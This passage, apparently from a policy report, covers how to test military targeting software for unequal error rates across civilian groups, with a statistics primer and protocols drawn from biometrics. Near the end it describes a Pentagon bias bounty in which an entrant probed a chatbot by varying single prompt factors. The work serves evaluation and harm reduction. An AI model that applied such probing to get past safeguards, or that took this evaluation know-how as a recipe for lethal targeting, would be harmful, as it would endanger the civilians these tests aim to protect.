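The two samples rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI, because they appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. Rejecting correct advice can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

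This experiment measured how much participants relied on the machine. The targets were aircraft, so the results cannot show whether cadets would reject wrong flags equally often for civilians from different populations. Military training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the cause is uncertain because they also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

People relied on the machine far more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in rapid succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one image had been marked, and a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random before they decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67%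 in the second (423 people). Its disagreement reduced their accuracy from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. They were, however, less willing to reverse a civilian identification than an enemy one.

Holbrook and colleagues used students and online volunteers and did not try to copy a military procedure, but comparing their study with the West Point test is still instructive. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a brief image. Similarly, an officer can check a flag against clear video of the person, but has little independent basis for disagreeing when shown only a score and the phone records behind it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also reports that people relied more on automation when rushed, which is a reason for concern about the 20 seconds that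 officers reportedly spent on each Lavender target.

Raising the software's threshold leaves fewer false flags, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people to review pairs of similar faces that four commercial systems had wrongly matched. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings and 21% of those from the strictest. Reviewers' error rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a similar result for examiners who choose from a list of candidates. This happens because better software finds more convincing lookalikes.

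Edakoth's reviewers also accepted only 67% of true matches, so they caught false matches partly because they tended to answer "different people". They did not see the software's verdict, but in practice reviewers often do. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* describes several experiments in which seeing the verdict made people more likely to agree with it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone, although a skilled minority did better. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses a possible remedy, which is to show the machine's answer only after the reviewer has made a first judgement.

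### How review changes the gap

Suppose software wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 civilians in group A and 3% of the 10,000 in group B. Reviewers reject 80% of the false flags in group A but only 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1% (100 people) | 3% (300 people) | 3 | 2 points |
| After review | 0.2% (20 people) | 1.5% (150 people) | 7.5 | 1.3 points |

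Review makes both groups safer, sparing 150 people in group B and 80 in group A. But a civilian in group B is now 7.5 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A, up from three times before review. The ratio rose because reviewers let through 50% of the false flags in group B and only 20% of those in group A, which multiplies the software's ratio by 2.5 (3 × 50/20 = 7.5). To bring group B's rate down to group A's 0.2%, reviewers would have to reject about 93% of group B's false flags.

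Reviewers might reject fewer false flags in group B because they know less about its clothing and customs, because the images of it are poorer, or because they expect to find fighters there. But if they know that the software performs badly on group B, they might check those flags more carefully and reject 90% of the false ones, compared with only 50% in group A. The final rates would then be 0.5% in group A and 0.3% in group B, reversing the gap.

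Reviewing flags does not change the missed-civilian rate, because the flags don't include the people the software overlooked. A reviewer can find those people only by also searching the original images.

The clearest evidence that human review can widen a gap comes from medicine. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, first alone and then with suggestions from a model. The suggestions raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. Although the model was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, the primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between the two widened by five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly.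 Groh and colleagues suggest that the primary-care doctors may not have known which suggestions they could rule out on dark skin.

A child-protection trial suggests the opposite. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases in which teams of US social workers decided which families to investigate. In a random selection of these cases, the teams could consult an algorithm's risk score. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also roughly halved several gaps in harm between groups, although those estimates were not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams produced fairer results than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test the algorithm without human oversight.

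These social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case as a group. An analyst who works alone from the same data as the software has neither advantage.

Results from other fields are also mixed. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment, human oversight made an AI system's shortlists fairer to women and men but did not remove the gap. A review of AI in the courts, *Man and machine* (2026), describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants but affected high-risk defendants differently by race.

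### Whether machines could be fairer than soldiers

Even a machine with unequal error rates might treat civilians more equally than soldiers do. Soldiers decide while tired and frightened, and their prejudices are hard to measure beforehand. Software gives the same score to the same input, and a force can test it on thousands of cases and correct the errors it finds. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

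Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but opposes letting software make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling these apart takes a kind of judgement that computation cannot supply. This argument is a reason to doubt results from simple recognition tasks, but it does not show that soldiers make this judgement equally well for every population.

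To show that software is fairer than trained soldiers, a force would need to test both on the same cases and compare their false-target and missed-civilian rates for each group. The soldiers and the software would each need the information they would have in the field, and the ground truth would have to come from an independent source. No such comparison appears to be public for distinguishing fighters from civilians. The face recognition results make the argument plausible, but they concern a different task and mostly untrained people.

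Software with a lower error rate than soldiers can still endanger more civilians, because it can examine far more people. Soldiers who wrongly flag 2% of 1,000 civilians endanger 20 people, while software that wrongly flags 0.5% of 100,000 endangers 500. A fault in one model also recurs in every unit that uses it, whereas prejudices vary from soldier to soldier.

If soldiers will review the software's flags, the force also has to test the two together and measure their combined error rates for each group, using the reviewers, evidence and time limits it will have in practice. Multiplying the software's false-target rate by the share of false flags that reviewers usually accept would give the wrong combined rate if the software's mistakes are unusually convincing or if its verdict sways the reviewers. Separate tests can also miss a gap between groups that appears only when people use the software,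 as happened when primary-care doctors in Groh's study used a model that was equally accurate across groups.

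## How many test cases are needed to find a difference

Tests of targeting software, soldiers or both together can compare groups only by the errors recorded, and a good system makes few errors. Suppose software wrongly flags 1% of civilians in one group and 2% in another. With 100 civilians from each group, a test will record on average one error in the first group and two in the second. In about 39% of such tests, the first group will have at least as many errors as the second, which hides or reverses the gap. Reliably finding a twofold difference at these rates takes thousands of civilians from each group, or tens of thousands if the rates are ten times lower.

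### What one group's results can show

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit a test result. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of tests. If software wrongly flags 3 of 300 civilians, the observed rate is 1% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. If it wrongly flags 100 of 10,000, the observed rate is the same, but the interval is only 0.8% to 1.2%.

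Measuring rare errors precisely takes very large tests. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, estimate that the number of comparisons needed to measure an error rate to within a tenth of its value is 370 divided by that rate. For a rate of 0.1%, that is 370,000 comparisons. They also checked published results on 62 test datasets for faces, fingerprints and other traits. In 16 of them, the actual false match rate could differ from the published one by more than 30%. The same was true of the false non-match rate in 24 datasets.

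A system can make no errors in a test and still have a sizeable error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show at that confidence level that a group's false-target rate is no higher than about 0.1%, a force therefore needs 3,000 error-free trials with that group.

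The rule is standard in drug safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that observing no harm does not prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Weapons testers have the same problem, because an error looks like a success when a civilian is wrongly labelled as a fighter. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within age and sex subgroups. If a force runs 3,000 trials without an observed error, spread equally over ten groups, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1% overall but about 1% for each group.

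Error-free runs are also a crude way to compare groups. If the true error rates were 0.005% and 0.05%, a tenfold gap, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 trials of each group.

### Comparing two groups

The number of test cases needed depends partly on two risks the tester accepts. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and testers usually set it at 5%. Statistical power is the chance of finding a difference that does exist, and the usual target is 80%. With 300 civilians per group, a test would have less than 20% power to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2%.

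Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula for the number of cases. When both groups are the same size, it becomes:

civilians per group = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true error rates, *a* is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and *b* is 0.84 for 80% power. The first factor is about 7.85. For error rates of 1% and 2%, the term in square brackets is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, which gives about 2,300 civilians per group, not counting any fighters in the test.

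| True rates in the two groups | Civilians per group, one comparison | Civilians per group, twelve comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 770 | 1,340 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4,050 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,750 | 13,560 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 41,200 |

A more accurate system is harder to test for a gap between groups. If both groups' error rates fall to a tenth of what they were, the ratio between them stays the same, but the test needs ten times as many civilians. These sample sizes are approximate because the tester has to guess the true error rates beforehand. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating those rates from an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

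The last column adjusts for the false alarms that repeated testing produces. If there are no real differences and a force makes twelve independent comparisons at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the twelve is tested at about 0.4%. Comparing six groups with a seventh on two error rates takes twelve comparisons. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) applies the correction even to a single pair of groups, testing the true-positive and false-positive gaps at 2.5% each.

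A force may also have far more test cases from one group than from another. Extra cases from the larger group help only up to a point. If 2,000 civilians are available from the group with the 2% rate, about 3,400 from the group with the 1% rate will give 80% power. With fewer than about 1,540 from the 2% group, no number from the 1% group will give 80% power, because the uncertainty about the 2% group's rate is too large on its own.

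Showing that a gap exceeds a tolerated amount takes more cases than showing that it exists, because the tester subtracts the tolerated gap from the expected gap before squaring the result in the formula. If the true rates are 1% and 2% and the force tolerates a gap of half a percentage point, the number of cases needed rises from 2,300 to about 9,300 per group.

### Why video frames are not separate cases

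These calculations assume the cases are independent, but frames from one video are not. Software that mistakes a man's spade for a rifle in one frame will probably make the same mistake in the next. The design effect measures how much this repetition inflates the apparent size of a test. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per person and *r* is the correlation between errors in frames of the same person. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the software is either right in all of a person's frames or wrong in all of them.

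Suppose a force films 200 people and takes 50 frames of each, 10,000 in all. If the correlation between frames of the same person is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, and the frames carry as much information as about 390 independent cases. If the software made no errors, a tester who treated every frame as independent would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.03%, when the correct limit would be nearly 0.8%.

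Filming the same people for longer adds little information. With the same correlation, ten frames each of 200 people are equivalent to about 360 independent cases, and even an unlimited number of frames would be equivalent to only 400. To match 2,300 independent cases with 50 frames per person, the force would have to film about 1,180 people from each group.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) found a similar limit in face recognition. In a large set of police mugshots, collecting more than 10 to 15 photographs per person had little benefit. If the photographs of a person are virtually identical, using all of them is no better than using one. The mugshots were sometimes taken years apart, so consecutive video frames would probably add even less.

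In face matching, comparisons also overlap, because each photograph appears in many of them. Fifty people with five photographs each provide about 30,600 comparisons between different people, but only 25 pairs if no one is used twice. In a simulation of this size, Fogliato and colleagues compared two algorithms with equal underlying false match rates. Methods that ignored or mishandled the overlap gave confidence intervals so narrow that a tester could wrongly conclude that one algorithm was worse. Fallahi and colleagues treat comparisons as independent, so their figure of 370,000 is a minimum when the same faces recur.

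Cases from the same day or place can also form clusters. Suppose a force tests a classifier on 2,300 civilians, 100 from each of 23 villages, and the correlation between results for people in the same village is only 0.02. The design effect is still almost 3, which leaves the equivalent of about 770 independent cases. To judge the strength of the evidence in a test report, readers therefore need the number of people, locations and recording days for each group, as well as the number of images.

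### Matched pairs

A force can reduce the number of test cases it needs by using matched pairs of scenes that differ only in the group trait. One pair might show the same man with the same spade in the same light, wearing the dress of group A in one scene and of group B in the other. Distance, weather and posture then affect both scenes equally, so they don't obscure the effect of the trait.

The analysis uses only discordant pairs, where the software is right about one scene and wrong about the other. If the trait makes no difference, the error in each discordant pair is as likely to be in group A's scene as in group B's. The exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test for data of this kind, calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If there are five discordant pairs and every error is in group B's scene, the probability of so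 one-sided a result in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level. With six such pairs, the probability is about 3.1%, which is significant.

In the best case, every error in a group A scene also occurs in the matching group B scene. With error rates of 1% for group A and 2% for group B, about one pair in 100 is then discordant, meaning that only the group B scene is misclassified. The test needs at least six such pairs, and a force must run about 790 pairs to have an 80% chance of getting them. That makes 1,580 scenes, compared with about 4,600 for two separate groups.

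Matching saves fewer test cases when some errors go the other way. If the system errs only on the group B scene in 1.5% of pairs and only on the group A scene in 0.5%, the gap is still one percentage point, but the force needs roughly 1,600 pairs. If errors in the two scenes are unrelated, it needs about 2,300, and matching saves no test cases. A tester who planned for 790 pairs without evidence from a pilot study would be relying on the most favourable assumption.

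Statisticians disagree about the exact test. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* gives the usual advice to use it when there are few discordant pairs, say under 20. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious. At a nominal 5% level, its actual false-alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend a "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided *p*-value. Five discordant pairs, all on one side, would then be enough, and the best case would take about 670 pairs instead of 790. The mid-*p* version does not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5%, although the rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined.

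Matched pairs also test less than a comparison of two populations does. They show whether changing the trait changes the software's output in the scenes tested, but not the false-target rate in a real district, where group B's civilians may also work at different hours or carry different tools.

### Small and overlapping groups

Even a large test set can have very few people in some groups once testers combine traits. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, had 78 groups, with a median of 308 patients per group. The smallest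 group, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

With 308 civilians per group, if one group's error rate were 1%, the other's would have to be nearly 5% for a test to have 80% power to detect the difference. In a group of 30 with a true error rate of 2%, more than half of tests would record no errors. Howard and colleagues point out that groups with no recorded errors become more likely as testers combine more traits, so ratios between groups are more often undefined.

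*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose software misses 40% of all civilians at long range, and the test includes three wheelchair users. Even if the software misses all three, that would happen by chance 6.4% of the time if its miss rate for wheelchair users were also 40%.

Testing every combination separately soon becomes unrealistic. The earlier example had 240 combinations of sex, age, ethnicity, dress and wheelchair use. Comparing one reference group with each of the others would take about 6,100 civilians per combination to distinguish a 1% error rate from 2% after a Bonferroni correction, or almost 1.5 million in all. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers methods for auditing many overlapping groups at once, either to certify limits on the disparities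 or to flag the groups with large ones.

Another approach is to pool information between groups. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' true rates vary around a common average, and it moves each group's observed rate towards that average. Groups with little data move furthest. One simple version is:

pooled estimate = average + *w* × (observed rate − average)

The weight *w* is the variance of the true rates between groups, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to sampling. Suppose the average false-target rate is 1%, and true rates typically differ from it by half a percentage point. If the software wrongly flags 4 of the 100 civilians tested in one group, the weight is about 0.2, and the model reduces the observed 4% to 1.6%. If it wrongly flags 400 of 10,000, the weight is about 0.96, and the model reduces the observed 4% only to 3.9%.

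Herlihy and colleagues estimate each group's rate with a regression that draws on related groups, so results for other women and other Hispanic patients inform the estimate for Hispanic women over 80. A penalty controls how much the model pools data across groups. With no penalty, the model returns each group's observed rate, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same rate. Their method and two older forms of pooling were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

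However, pooling reduced uncertainty much less than it improved the estimates. The regression's confidence intervals were at most about 20% narrower than the standard ones, roughly the gain from having 50% more cases. A competing model gave narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

Pooling also assumes that a small group resembles the others, and in targeting there may be good reason to doubt this. If the 100 civilians in the example are herders whose long sticks look like rifles, their true error rate may be 4%, and the pooled estimate of 1.6% would hide most of the problem. The model can also miss errors that depend on a combination of traits. In the earlier example of young herders and older townspeople, a model that only adds an effect of age to an effect of herding would estimate 1% for all four groups, instead of 2% for two of them and zero for the others. Testers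 can reduce these risks by adding relevant features to the model, such as whether a person is carrying a long tool, and by publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

### Showing that two rates are close

A test that finds no significant difference between two groups does not show that they are treated equally, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of high-risk patients that their model missed, but the confidence intervals were very wide, and they concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a force could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people.

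Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, make the same objection to audits of insurance prices, and add that a very large sample will make even a trivial gap statistically significant. They recommend equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. The tester assumes that the gap is too large, and passes the system only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

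The tester first has to fix a margin, which is the largest gap that would be acceptable. As *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out, a test at the 5% level is passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction. Huang and Hooker's protocol has three possible outcomes: pass, fail and insufficient information. With a margin of half a percentage point either way, some possible results would be:

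| Civilians per group | Observed rates | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% and 1.1% | −0.65 to 0.85 | No | Insufficient information |
| 7,000 | 1.0% and 1.1% | −0.18 to 0.38 | No | Pass |
| 200,000 | 1.0% and 1.1% | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Pass |
| 10,000 | 1.0% and 2.0% | 0.72 to 1.28 | Yes | Fail |

Passing such a test takes a lot of data even when the groups' true error rates are equal. If both rates are 1%, a force needs about 6,800 civilian test cases per group for an 80% chance of passing with this margin, or about 1,700 with a margin of one percentage point.

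Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) give an example from health insurance in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. They tested their own company's software, which recommends whether to approve treatments, against nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. They set a margin of five percentage points in advance and used a stricter 95% interval. Most comparisons met the margin, but the comparison by race was inconclusive because too few records gave the patient's race. An ordinary significance test could have made that result look reassuring.

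A five-point margin would be far too wide for a false-target rate. If software wrongly flagged 1% of civilians in one group, that margin could allow a rate of almost 6% in another. Even a half-point margin could mean 5,000 more people wrongly flagged in one group if the software scanned a million civilians in each. Two groups with rates of 30% could also pass, so a force would still need a cap on each group's rate. The margin and the cap are both judgements about how much harm is tolerable. If the force chose them after seeing the results, it could loosen them until the system passed.

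## Test protocols before fielding

A large sample is of little use if the people in it differ from those the software will classify in the field, or if nobody knows which of them are civilians. A test protocol, the written plan that testers follow, has to address both problems before anyone runs the software. Biometrics, which includes face and fingerprint recognition, already has such protocols, and a military force could reuse much of their structure.

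### Working models from biometrics

ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024), covers how to measure differences in biometric systems' performance between demographic groups. Before the test, the tester must write down which groups and error rates to compare, how large a gap matters, how many people the test needs and why, and what risk of finding a false difference or missing a real one is acceptable.

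The tester also has to establish each person's group, and ISO advises against guessing it from the image the software will process. If a tester infers ethnicity from the width of a face, for example, a distorting lens can change both the group label and the match score, creating a false link between them. The same mistake is easy to make with drone footage. An analyst who labels people as herders by how they look on screen will put some of the people in blurred images in the wrong group, and the software is also more likely to misclassify those people.

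The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used better labels. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) describes a DHS test in which 345 people stated their race, an instrument measured their skin tone, and nine devices photographed them. In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (2022), Vemury and Sirotin reported that images from commercial systems did not show skin tone reliably. They also found that match scores varied with skin tone among Black volunteers but not among white ones, which a comparison by race alone would not have shown.

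The ISO standard applies only to biometric recognition. It leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and it gives no guidance on finding a gap's cause. It lists clothing, behaviour, injury and disability as relevant but has no specific rules for them, although in targeting they may matter more than sex or ethnicity. ISO marked the standard for revision in January 2025, so it may soon change.

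NIST and DHS run different kinds of test. NIST runs algorithms on large collections of stored photographs. Developers take part voluntarily and free of charge. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that NIST had evaluated 1,633 prototypes from 376 developers since 2017. NIST can test every algorithm on the same images, but the results measure only the algorithm, not the camera that will supply its pictures.

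DHS runs scenario tests of complete systems, using new volunteers and simulating one use, such as a land border crossing. It had selected more than 200 commercial systems for these tests by late 2022. According to Vemury and Sirotin, the best systems in one round identified over 98% of people in every group. The median system fell short of the required level for volunteers with darker skin, and the worst had a 10% difference by skin tone. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reported that errors generally came from the cameras rather than the recognition algorithms. A test of the algorithms alone would have missed most of those errors.

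A scenario test can also reveal a weak step that an overall accuracy figure does not show. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that an airport identity check worked more than 99% of the time with over 1,600 volunteers, and that the results did not vary significantly by age, gender, race or skin tone. But Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports that an algorithm used before the matching step was accurate only 88% to 97% of the time, depending partly on those same traits. The Transportation Security Administration responded by having staff take a photograph manually, which adds two or three seconds. A military force has no such easy remedy, because its safe fallback is to hold fire and it will be under pressure not to do so.

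Targeting tests can follow DHS tests in using a written plan, recording groups separately and using the real sensor, but they cannot establish ground truth in the same way. A volunteer in a DHS test is certainly the person in their photograph, whereas the people in a targeting test are usually fighters only because the testers told them to play that part.

### A protocol for targeting software

Adapted to targeting, the procedure has seven steps.

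1. The force states where and how it will use the software, including the district, season, time of day, camera, altitude and kind of target, and what people will do with a flag. ISO requires testers to report any difference between the test and these conditions, because it may change the size of the gap.

2. People who know the area list the groups at risk and the civilian activities that software could mistake for fighting. SIPRI suggests involving gender and cultural advisers. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) goes further, arguing that underrepresented groups should help define what counts as fair, and that disagreements about this are part of the test. Residents may not speak freely to a foreign army, so aid workers or members of the diaspora may have to advise as well.

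3. The force fixes the measures, a cap on each group's false-target and missed-civilian rates, the largest acceptable gap, the minimum precision and the threshold. The developer should not set these limits, because it profits if the system passes. The test must use the threshold that the force will use in the field. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that most face recognition studies still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, which can hide a gap that appears when everyone faces the same one.

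4. Testers collect data that the developers have not used. If the same people or villages appear in both the training and the test data, the software may do well on them and badly on everyone else. To rule this out, testers need to see the training data or record new scenes. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states take that position.

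5. Testers run the version that the force will field, with its real sensor and, if people will check its flags, with those reviewers. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the DHS test site, gave Maryland similar advice on buying face recognition. Developers update their algorithms often, so a buyer should check that the version tested is the version on sale.

6. The force applies the limits it set in step 3. If the data are insufficient to show that a group's error rate is below the cap, the system has not passed. The force may still use it for a narrower task or in a smaller area where it did pass.

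7. The force tests again after any change to the model, sensor, target profile, threshold or region. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly extend their recommended practices for US security agencies to maintenance and updates. Testers should keep some data sealed for this purpose. Developers who learn which cases failed can correct those cases alone, and a second test on the same data would then make the software look better than it is.

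### What each kind of test can find

Testers can gather the evidence for steps 4 and 5 in five main ways, which differ in how they establish the right answer.

| Method | Source of ground truth | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images, scored by group | Records made during filming | Gaps in everyday situations | Rare situations and new conditions |
| Matched synthetic scenes | The scene's designer | The effect of a single trait | Details the designer left out |
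| Field trials with role-players | The script | Failures of the sensor, software and reviewers together | Rare errors and real combat behaviour |
| Silent running | Later investigation, if there is any | Unexpected flags in real conditions | Errors that the investigators share |
| Outside testers | Reproduction and judging of each finding | Kinds of failure nobody had listed | How common each failure is |

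Comparing rare errors takes thousands of cases, and recorded images are usually the cheapest way to get them. Testers can estimate a false-target rate from video of farmers who agreed to be filmed for a day, but usually not from combat footage, because its labels are less reliable.

Collecting new recordings takes time, even in peacetime. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) reports that a US government agency recruited 3,991 people from five ethnic and racial groups between August 2023 and April 2024. The results exclude others who dropped out midway for technical or personal reasons. If people for whom the technology failed were more likely to drop out, the published error rates would be too low, and the technology would appear to work better than it did for a group with more such failures. A military test should therefore report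 dropouts by group.

Filming civilians also puts them at risk. Experts consulted by SIPRI warned that data suited to a particular place require more surveillance of its people. Footage collected to protect herders would show their routes, wells and companions, which an intelligence officer might want to know. An independent body could hold the recordings, prohibit any other use and delete them after a fixed period. Consent is still doubtful when an armed force asks for it in an area it controls, because people may fear the consequences of refusing.

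With synthetic scenes, testers don't have to film anyone and can easily produce matched pairs. The designer knows whether a man is holding a spade or a rifle, having put it there, and can depict situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child beside an ambush. But the software may react to a shadow or texture that no real camera would record. Testers can check for this by making synthetic copies of some real scenes and comparing the results. If the software flags 2% of the civilians in the real scenes and 10% in the copies, the synthetic error rates are unreliable, although a large difference within pairs would still be worth investigating on real images.

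In a field trial, the script determines who is a fighter. Volunteers walk, work, carry weapons or surrender in front of the real sensor, so the trial can reveal a camera that fails at dusk or reviewers who accept every flag. IDSL says a biometric scenario test typically needs hundreds of volunteers for a statistically significant result, and measuring rare errors takes far more. Scripted trials are also limited because nobody on either side fears dying, and role-players who pretend to be fighters will behave as the writers imagine fighters behave.

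Consent is simpler in a trial, because volunteers can learn what they are agreeing to and can leave. DHS collected its data under a protocol for research on human subjects. But local people who help a foreign army may face reprisals, and actors hired at home may not know how to carry a rifle or drive cattle as a herder would. One compromise is to hold the trial in a safe area with refugees or diaspora members, provided their legal status does not depend on taking part.

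In silent running, the software processes live data while officers work without seeing its output. This is the most realistic method, but comparing the software's classifications with the officers' measures agreement, not accuracy. If both mistake herders for fighters, the error counts as a success. Without ground truth, testers can still compare how often the software flags each group. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* uses a similar measure, statistical parity, and notes that it does not account for whether the classifications are correct. A high flag rate for one group is therefore only a reason to investigate, and the investigators need sources that neither the software nor the officers used.

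The people observed during silent running have not consented, and the method works only if a force is already watching them. Testers should also decide in advance what to do if the software detects a family that officers have overlooked beside a target, because withholding that information to protect the experiment could get the family killed. A sensible rule would let a separate monitor warn the officers at once and record that the warning ended the comparison for that case.

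Outside testers look for failures without following the force's list of likely confusions. They might discover that the software flags men carrying irrigation pipes, which no adviser had mentioned. Because they search for failures deliberately, the number they find does not give an error rate. A hundred findings may come from one common fault or a hundred rare ones, and testers may find more failures for one group only because they searched more for failures affecting it.

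### What armed forces have tested

Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) describes a public contest in which the Pentagon offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in an open-source chatbot. The contest ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024, and the Pentagon said a second would follow. The rules defined bias as a disproportionate impact on a class protected by US federal law, which covers traits such as race, sex and disability, but not herding or the use of prepaid phones.

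The winner, who blogs as securingdev, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. Entrants needed five valid findings to qualify, and the winner submitted 150 in all. The winner held most of a prompt constant and varied one factor, much as a tester does with matched scenes. In one test, the model chose the same three of five people ten times in a row, which the winner calculated would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time.

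That result shows that the choice was not random, but it does not show bias. A model may give the same answer every time it is given the same text for a legitimate reason, such as one candidate's longer experience. To show bias, a tester would have to swap the candidates' names or sexes, keep their qualifications fixed, and see whether the swap changed which qualifications the model chose.

The contest also had trouble with ground truth. According to the winner, the organisers had no agreed categories for scoring findings and no clear guidelines on what counted as bias. They rejected some findings because the model had used words such as "may" or "likely", and changed their minds about others. A contest for targeting software would need written rules on these points before it began, such as whether a flag that a reviewer would probably reject counts as an error.

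DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) describes a later exercise in military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and analysts used fictional cases to test three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, and a spokesperson said that some of the biases were related to demographics. The Pentagon did not name the models or give error rates by group in its answers to DefenseScoop. It planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products, which could make such rates measurable.

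Neither exercise involved targeting, and no public military test of targeting software appears to report its results by population group.

### A worked example: herders who carry rifles

An invented case shows how the protocol would handle civilians who carry weapons. A force wants software that flags armed men in drone video so that analysts can consider them as targets. In step 1, the force specifies a grazing district in the dry season, in daylight, with one type of camera. The district has 34,000 farmers and townspeople, 6,000 herders and perhaps 200 fighters.

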